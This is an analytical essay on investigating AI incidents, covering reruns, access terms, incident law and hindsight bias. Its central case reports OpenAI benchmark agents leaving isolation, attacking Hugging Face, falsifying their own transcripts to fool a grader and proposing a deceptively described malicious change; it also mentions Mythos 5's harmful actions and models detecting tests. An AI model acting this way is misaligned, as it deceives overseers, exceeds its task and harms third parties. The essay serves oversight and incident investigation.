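Investigators may be unable to rerun the model involved in an incident, because companies retire old versions and outside investigators may never have had access. A successor is a poor substitute. In Anthropic's simulated version of the repository incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Mythos 5.1. An investigator who had only the later model would have underestimated how likely the original behaviour was.

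Incidents involving live services are also hard to rerun. In July, real people read Mythos 5's messages and replied to them. Investigators can't repeat those exchanges, so a simulator has to predict what the people would have written. AISI used Claude Opus 5 both as the simulator and to classify the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. Anthropic lists simulated results among the limits of its own replays. The predictions may be good, but an error in them could change what the agent does next, and over dozens of turns the rerun could diverge widely from the original.

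Models can also notice the simulation, which can bias the results in either direction. A model may behave worse than it would in real life if it thinks its actions have no consequences, or better if it suspects a test of its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of AISI's wider runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested Astra early, also concluded that the model's awareness of being tested weakened Apollo's findings. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, so its results are easier to interpret.

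Rerunning the AI system can't test human or organisational causes. Investigators could rerun Trajectory's agents without the instruction never to give up, but they can't rerun the month in which a manager was on leave and nobody took over. Rerunning AISI's exercise with the safety filters switched on would test whether they could have stopped Mythos 5, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But a rerun wouldn't show why nobody caught the mistake in the instructions before the exercise began. Investigators would have to ask the people who wrote and checked them.

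## Who gets the evidence, and on what terms

After most AI incidents, the company that ran the system controls the model, the records and access to the staff. Outsiders can gain access in roughly three ways: the company may invite them in, it may hire them to investigate, or a public body may have the legal power to demand documents and testimony.

The NTSB had such powers in Tempe. The United States had no comparable agency to send to OpenAI in July 2026, when the company's agents attacked another business during a test.

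### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

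OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, were unusually open about their terms:

| Term | What they got |
|---|---|
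| Time | Two days on site at first, then two return visits, for six days in all |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, their reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark contributed (OpenAI asked for the last one) |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose; nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later |
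| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| The main model | No access |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, apart from the general scope and terms |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 |

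The choice of transcripts could easily have undermined the inquiry. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then another 200 or so, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and traced 25 percent. The first two drafts of the report therefore relied on a minority of the relevant activity.

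In mid-August OpenAI supplied a much larger set, this time including every ExploitGym run in the period whose record mentioned the message board. The investigators then found the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages. One miss in 100 is still compatible with a gap of about 5 percent, and many transcripts were missing short stretches, but this set was a far better basis for conclusions. This check is useful even if nobody suspects the company of hiding anything, because a search for signs of intrusion will miss agents that did the preparatory work.

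### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how their work would be graded. The first explanation had been that they were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't allow anyone to get in. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this grader.

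An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled about 60 as mainly trying to understand the grader and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that ExploitGym's public code penalises flags obtained in the wrong way. It was therefore reasonable, though mistaken, for the agents to think they would be graded on this. OpenAI hadn't switched on such a grader, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

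This makes the optimisation target harder to identify. The stated purpose was to measure hacking skill, and OpenAI scored the agents on whether they submitted the right flag. Neither explains the attack, which earned the agents nothing they couldn't already have had. To explain it, an investigator needs to know what the agents *believed* the scoring rule was, and only their chains of thought showed that.

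Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the others rather than simply maximise their own scores, although many of these thought they had already spoiled their chances. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one gave its reason for carrying on anyway as "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one refused to take part. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

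### Falsified records

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained false entries. The agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, the agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the record showed the reply "SPOOFTEST".

The agents seem to have wanted to deceive the imagined grader, and their reasoning rarely mentioned deceiving people. The motive makes little difference to how far an investigator can trust the record. The search for deception on an earlier visit missed all of these entries, and the later search that found them still missed some. A more careful forgery might leave no evidence in the transcript.

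Investigators need a second record that the subject of the investigation couldn't alter. This worked in Tempe, where the tablet's log contradicted the operator's account. Hugging Face also had its own record, and its forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anyone with both sets of records could check whether each action in one appears in the other. Wijk and colleagues used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details, but their inquiry was about the agents' behaviour and they didn't attempt a full comparison.

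### A participant as analyst

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens. Three people couldn't read them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

The model made mistakes that a competent human probably wouldn't have made. One copy left out a lot of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to take the side of the agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The copy analysing this didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to review the episode, it suggested that the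 first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. That is a serious weakness if models are willing to cover for each other. For now, ordinary error and excessive charity seem more likely than lying.

Searching large sets of transcripts without AI isn't realistic. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for its own incidents, one of which had gone unnoticed from January to August. A person who read one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read all 481 million.

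Investigators can check the AI analyst by planting transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and seeing how many it finds. They can also use a model from a different company, although the report doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed this, which several LessWrong readers asked. A third option is to hide the investigated model's reasoning from the analyst. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that, in Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents, a monitor flagged 1 percent of actions when it could read the model's chain of thought and about 50 percent when it couldn't. But an analyst that sees only actions would have missed the agents' beliefs about the grader, so it makes sense to run both versions and examine the cases where they disagree.

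Two separate searches also give a rough idea of what both have missed. If the first finds *n*₁ cases, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* cases appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one model finds 96 falsified transcripts, another finds 80, and 60 are on both lists. Together they have found 116, and the formula gives an estimated total of 128, so about 12 remain to be found. This assumes the models miss cases independently. If both miss the same subtle forgeries, the true number is higher, which is another reason not to use two copies of the same model.

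### How independent was it?

Critics on LessWrong objected to nearly every term. OpenAI had chosen the dates and limited the questions. It withheld the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity, so nobody could rerun the incident, and it could remove passages from the report. One reader argued that METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill, which would influence any investigator even if OpenAI removed nothing. The reader asked for "NTSB-level access" and control over what to publish.

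Two senators took up the complaint. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms. The letter also said that researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 more posts by the agents. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), accused OpenAI of redacting many important details from its report.

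The investigators had disclosed most of these limits themselves. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flagged in the text. The flagged removals include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also let them quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, while their private draft had over 100. They admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission confirms the critics' point that a company can influence a report without redacting it.

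There is also good evidence against a whitewash. When the investigators complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more, and they found the falsified records on the third visit. If OpenAI had wanted a whitewash, it would probably have ended their access after the first two days.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outsiders' report. The two shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' work. The outsiders didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

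The inquiry is therefore fairly reliable on what the agents did, but it offers almost no evidence on why OpenAI let them do it, because that was outside the agreed questions. Some events still provide leads. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI started a security investigation, paused some tests and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the messages that agents had left there. On 7 July it approved a restart, and within a day agents were leaving messages again.

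An investigator interested in incentives would want to know who approved the restart, what they knew about the earlier messages and whether anyone had argued for a longer pause. OpenAI researchers also told the outsiders that the company's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The same letter from Blumenthal, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), quotes a remark that Time magazine attributes to an OpenAI employee, that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. That sounds like the normalisation of deviance, but showing it would take more evidence than one remark, possibly from the records of how staff handled each earlier case.

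### A law firm's inquiry at Cruise

A company that hires its own investigators can let them examine what OpenAI left out. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

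The next day Cruise's staff met regulators and city officials without telling them about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers collected more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that over 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Staff had planned to show officials a video of the whole crash without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody described what the officials might have missed. Meanwhile, the company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that a Cruise car had caused the original collision. The lawyers blamed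 several failings, including poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

This is detailed evidence about incentives, a kind that METR and Redwood never saw. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, supplied the technical evidence. It found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over instead of staying where it was, which is a sensible way to get out of the traffic.

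Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent is the weak point, because Cruise was the client, its own conduct was in question, and the firm couldn't compel the regulators to give their side. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission doesn't refute the finding, since a company can be responsible for a false report that no single employee planned. But someone who read only the firm's conclusion would have thought Cruise's conduct less serious than prosecutors later established.

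### Robodebt and the power to compel

Robodebt shows what an inquiry can obtain when people have to answer its questions. The scheme used a simple automated calculation, not AI. Australia's welfare agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses the job and spends six months on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights on benefits. The system would count A$13,000 as undeclared income, and the agency would demand money back unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people this way before stopping in November 2019.

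A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, took evidence from more than 100 people and reported in July 2023. An Australian Royal Commission can summon witnesses and demand documents, and refusing is an offence. Witnesses generally can't stay silent to avoid incriminating themselves, but the law mostly prevents anyone from using their testimony against them in court.

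The documents showed that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Early in 2015, officials told the minister that the law would need to change. The proposal that reached the Cabinet left out that warning and said no new legislation was necessary. The government was looking for budget savings, and the scheme was expected to save well over A$1 billion. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it.

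The commission also found that the agency had paid the consultancy PwC close to A$1 million to review the scheme, and that PwC never delivered its final report. Without the commission's power to demand papers, outsiders might never have learned that the work existed. Frontline staff also gave evidence, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had warned her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was raising debts people didn't owe.

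On incentives, this is the strongest evidence of the three cases, because it includes what people wrote at the time about money and law. Here is how the three compare:

| | Workarounds | Optimisation target | Organisational incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited access (OpenAI) | The agents' own, in great detail; staff habits hardly at all | What the agents believed about their grader, but not how training had shaped them | Outside the agreed questions |
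| Company-commissioned (Cruise) | How staff handled regulators, from messages and interviews | Why the car pulled over, from engineers with the company's data | Concern about the press; the findings on blame came from the company's own lawyers |
| Compulsory powers (Robodebt) | How caseworkers' checks had changed, from sworn evidence | A formula that anyone could work through by hand | Budget papers, legal advice and Cabinet documents |

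The cases differ in too many other ways to rank the methods. Robodebt's formula was easy to understand, whereas a judge with a subpoena would have struggled with 1,300 transcripts in which some entries were false. The commission also started work nearly three years after the scheme stopped, while METR and Redwood published within seven weeks of the attack. An AI incident that did serious harm would probably need technical specialists working under somebody who can compel answers.

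### What METR asks for

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations just before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder summarises the questions it wants answered. Some concern the behaviour:

- which models took part, under what conditions, and with what safeguards in place;
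- how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident;
- whether it tried to deceive people or colluded with other copies;
- whether it would have done something worse in different circumstances.

Others concern the root cause:

- whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour;
- whether it appeared suddenly or unexpectedly;
- whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

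METR also lists the access that this requires. Compared with what its staff got at OpenAI, the list shows how far invited access fell short:

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Not possible for the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the environments | Transcripts covering most of the activity |
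| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, mainly about the agents and the data |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| Retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the agreed questions |

The two missing items at the bottom could show where the behaviour came from. METR accepts that a full investigation might take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower one first. Its list covers the system's optimisation target thoroughly but, as summarised, includes little about what the organisation rewarded. Interviews could cover that if the terms allowed investigators to ask managers about deadlines and approvals, as well as asking researchers about agents.

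Anthropic has since gone further in giving METR access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The first results concern general risks rather than a particular incident, but they do show something about the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) predates the new arrangement and was based only on an internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it redacted nothing.

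METR's evaluators had much deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it included a table describing the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

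Better access therefore led to a report that outsiders are less able to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards, because evaluators have no settled methods for certifying that a system is safe. This is somewhat less of a problem for incidents. Whether an agent sent a certain message is a simpler question than how much risk a company is running, and a trusted outsider's word can do more to settle it.

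### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the most explicit duty to investigate. Under Article 73 of its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, must report a serious incident to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

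That last rule is well designed, because companies want to repair a dangerous system at once, and a hurried repair can destroy the version that failed. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and almost none of them would be subject to it yet under the timetable the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Parliament and the member states backed the same dates in the spring of 2026.

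Since August 2025, EU law has required providers of the largest general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise to analyse the root cause and keep the incident's documentation for at least five years. The analysis has to cover the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It doesn't have to cover staffing, deadlines or targets, so a company could comply fully without examining the incentives it had set.

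California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires notification. A developer of the most advanced models has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The notice must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The law doesn't require the developer to find the root cause or let outsiders examine the model, and it doesn't specifically require the developer to preserve the evidence.

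The definition is also narrow. Several of its categories require death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified records, apparently to fool a grader, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It too mainly requires developers to tell the state that an incident has happened. A short deadline helps officials respond, but a company will seldom understand an incident's cause within three days of learning about it.

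After the Hugging Face incident, officials had to rely on more general powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Letters from individual members of Congress are easier to resist. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a reply complaining that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI itself has asked Congress to require companies to give written notice when a model gets around security controls.

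### The case against wider duties

Privacy is an obstacle when an incident involves customers. An agent's transcript may contain medical questions, private emails or a client's source code, and the people who wrote them never agreed to let an investigator read them. A duty to keep everything for years would also create a large store of sensitive material that somebody could steal. Privacy is a much smaller obstacle for incidents like the one at OpenAI, where the agents were working on a benchmark.

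Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because the cause of an incident may lie in how a company trained its model, which its competitors would like to know. Security raises a similar problem, because a full account of an attack can help others repeat it. But both are mainly arguments about who may see the evidence. Aviation investigators routinely handle confidential designs, and an agency could examine a model on the company's premises and publish only what readers need.

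The strongest objection is that liability discourages candour. If an attorney general may read any internal message, company lawyers will advise engineers to write less down, and a near miss that nobody has to report may never be recorded. Nurses who feared punishment similarly hid their workarounds. METR's investigators had this in mind when they worried about deterring future invitations to investigate.

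Robodebt suggests a partial answer, which is to compel people to talk but limit how their testimony can be used. Those limits can hurt victims, who may need the same testimony to win compensation. The limits also need careful drafting, so that a company can't make an embarrassing document unusable in court just by handing it to the safety investigators.

These objections carry little weight against a narrow duty to preserve evidence after a serious incident. A company could keep the model version, the logs and the approval records under seal, and delete them after a fixed period if no investigator asked for them. OpenAI has in effect done this with its main model, which it says it deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. That may be a sensible precaution with a model that helped to attack another company. It also leaves open the possibility of a rerun, although the messages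 erased on 6 July, before the attack, are gone.

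## How far analysts agree and how hindsight misleads them

Two investigators who have every log and email can still name different causes for the same incident, partly because every cause has causes of its own. Kiro could delete the environment because its role was too broad, the role was too broad because somebody had set it up that way, and that person had reasons too. Nothing in the events identifies one of these causes as the root. Critics of the term "root cause" argue that it only names the point at which the analyst stopped looking for earlier causes.

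### Stop rules

Jens Rasmussen described what makes people stop looking for causes, which safety researchers call stop rules. People may run out of information, reach an explanation that sounds familiar, or find something they know how to fix. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), an essay for scuba divers, retells Rasmussen's example of a short circuit that sets a house on fire. People who live among wooden houses with open wiring accept the short circuit as the cause at once, while those who live among brick houses ask why the fuse didn't blow.

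The choice of method also affects where an investigation ends. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals and concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions behind its manual. All eight treated an accident as a complicated chain of events. An investigator who followed such a manual could easily miss that Uber's software and its operator had each been relying on the other. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) compared professional accident boards in several countries and described the choice of stop rule as arbitrary.

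Lundberg and colleagues also questioned 22 investigators from fields such as rail, shipping, nuclear power and patient safety for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). According to Gareth Lock's essay for The Human Diver, the most common answer was that the analysis stops once the investigator can propose a remedy, and anything further back is treated as background. Lock had trained staff at a construction company whose client often pressed it to deliver, which led to errors. Lock asked whether the company's incident reports ever mentioned the client, and they didn't.

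*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes what can happen when a hospital stops its analysis early. A patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital introduced training, a poster about double checks, and a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for selecting the lens. A year later another patient received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. One recurrence could be bad luck, but a protocol that relies on the surgeon to select the lens can't do much to prevent this kind of error.

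Peerally and colleagues partly blame the name "root cause analysis", because it implies there is one cause to find. Hospital teams also work to deadlines (60 days in the UK and 45 in the US) and investigate people they must keep working with. They may therefore settle on "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the hospital can't or won't change. If a supplier's product contributed, the hospital may end up treating the problem as its own. A hospital that buys an AI model trained on a bad label is in this position, because it can't retrain the model.

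A good reply to these critics is that every investigation has to end somewhere, and since the purpose is prevention, it makes sense to stop at a cause that somebody can change. An investigation that ended at human nature or the profit motive would be no use to anyone. Lundberg and colleagues seem to accept much of this. They warn against believing in the "rationality" of investigations, but not against believing in their "sensibility", in a line from their 2010 paper quoted by the safety writer Ben Hutchinson.

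The reply works only if investigators declare where they chose to stop, because people differ in what they can change. An engineer at AWS can narrow Kiro's permissions but can't abolish a company-wide target for using AI, whereas a senior executive can. The Human Diver recommends that investigators report where they stopped and why. An AWS team could write that it had stopped at the missing approval because it controls approvals, and that it had not examined the pressure to use AI tools. The executive would then know what was left to investigate.

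### Judging with the outcome known

Investigators also know the outcome, which the people they are judging did not. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, reports the classic experiment on how this knowledge affects judgement. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without learning what had happened. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. That outcome was different for each group.

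Students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. This roughly doubled the odds, so a risk that looked like 20 percent beforehand would look like about 33 percent afterwards.

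Judging an outcome more likely after learning that it happened could be partly reasonable. Somebody who hears that the Gurkhas won might sensibly conclude that mountains matter more in war than they had thought. So Fischhoff told other students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than students who had never heard it. In a third experiment, students who knew the ending had to guess what uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither instruction reduced the bias significantly. This is a problem for methods such as CAST, which ask the investigator to work out why an action made sense at the time, because trying to ignore the outcome isn't enough to remove the bias.

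Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight can also distort how people read the warnings before an AI incident. Before OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update, some of its testers felt that the update was slightly off. At the time this was a vague remark alongside good test results, but anyone who knows what followed will read it as a clear signal.

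Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a substantial average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. One failure, by Pinto in 2024, found no statistically significant difference, which could mean that the effect is absent or that the sample was too small to detect it. In the other, Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original has low replicability. Given these results, it would be unwise to assume that hindsight adds 10 points to every judgement.

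The evidence on professionals judging other professionals is more worrying for incident investigation. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent. Making a temporary injury permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent injury temporary raised it by 28.

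In experiments on medical decisions and gambles, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that participants rated the decision maker's thinking as better when things turned out well, even though those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't count. A reviewer working from a case summary could defend judging this way, because a terrible outcome might be a sign that the doctor made a mistake the summary didn't mention. That defence doesn't apply to these experiments, where participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker.

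The bias probably makes reviews of near misses too lenient. In July 2026 the maintainer of a software project refused the malicious code that Mythos 5 had submitted during the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. If the maintainer had accepted it and thousands of users had installed it, outsiders would probably have judged the design of the exercise far more severely, even though the design would have been the same.

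### How to measure agreement

Simple percentages make analysts look more consistent than they are, because even two people who guess will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two analysts agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

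Suppose two analysts read 100 incident files and decide in each case whether pressure from management contributed:

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 15 | 5 |
| **A says no** | 10 | 70 |

Analysts A and B agree on 85 of 100 files. A says yes to 20 percent of the files and B to 25 percent, so by chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, or 65 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, which is moderate agreement.

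The correction matters most for rare causes. If each analyst says yes to only five files, and never to the same one, they still agree on 90 of the 100. Kappa is then slightly below zero, which is right because they haven't agreed on any case where pressure mattered.

### Do the accident methods give consistent results?

Kappa suits tasks in which analysts label a fixed set of items. AcciMap and CAST also require analysts to find the items, so researchers often measure how much the analysts' lists of causes overlap. For a long time hardly anyone measured this. Kate Branford pointed out in a thesis on AcciMap that people were implicitly assuming the method was valid and reliable.

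One comparison used four published analyses of a single accident, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP, the theory behind CAST. The causes in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65 percent, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38 percent. The overlap between analyses made with different methods was as low as 8 percent. Four analyses are far too few to be conclusive, but in these figures the choice of method affected the result even more than the choice of analyst did.

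*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* tested AcciMap, CAST and a related method called AcciNet on a larger scale, with 30 expert analysts who worked about 180 hours in total. Results correlated positively for all three methods, but only weakly to moderately. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST. The methods did not differ meaningfully in how well analysts reproduced their own earlier work.

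This counts against Stanton and colleagues' preference for AcciMap in analysing the Uber crash, though consistency is only one of the things an investigator might want. It is also a reason not to treat any one team's map as definitive, whichever method the team used.

HFACS should produce more agreement because its categories are fixed. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* describes a test in which 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day workshop sorted 95 causes from real industrial accidents into the system's 19 categories, then did so again two weeks later. This is a good test of whether people apply the labels consistently. But the researchers supplied the causes, five for each category, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that two analysts who started with the same logs and interviews would notice the same things.

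The two approaches can be combined. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested a set of categories for using AcciMap to investigate accidents on led outdoor activities. The set has 14 broad codes, divided into 107 specific factors. The specific factors are more useful for deciding what to fix, but having 107 to choose from gives analysts many more ways to disagree.

Analysts can also agree and be wrong. Two analysts who learned HFACS from the same instructor might both file the Uber software's failures under "technical environment", which would obscure the main problem. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues therefore tested validity in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* by comparing analyses with a reference. For a real accident, though, no analysis is known to be correct, so the reference can only be what other experts thought.

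### Causes taken from press reports

Most AI incidents never get an investigation, so researchers who want to count causes across many incidents have to rely largely on news stories. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes for this purpose. Pittaras and McGregor's *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) describes the one most concerned with causes, known as Goals, Methods and Failures:

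- **Goals** are what the system was for, such as translation or face recognition.
- **Methods** are how its developers built it, for example with a particular kind of neural network.
- **Failures** are technical reasons for the harm, such as training data that don't match the people or situations the system meets in use.

Each label is marked "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly the evidence supports it. This is a sensible precaution because readers can count the firm labels separately from the guesses. But two levels are rather few, since "potential" covers both near certainties and hunches.

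The scheme also leaves out most of what the three questions are about. "Face recognition" describes what a system is used for, but doesn't specify which quantity the developers trained it to maximise. The causes of failure listed in the scheme are all technical, so it has no category for a workaround or a sales target. Other schemes can fill some of the gaps, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The database's founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently.

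Language models make it feasible to classify every incident, and the 2026 study of 1,256 incidents is a useful example of how to check the results. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which incidents had happened at work. Two researchers first classified a random 100 incidents independently, agreeing with a kappa of 0.79, and then resolved their differences. GPT-5's agreement with their final answers was lower, at 0.66. After the researchers examined the errors and rewrote the prompt, agreement on the same 100 incidents rose to 0.85.

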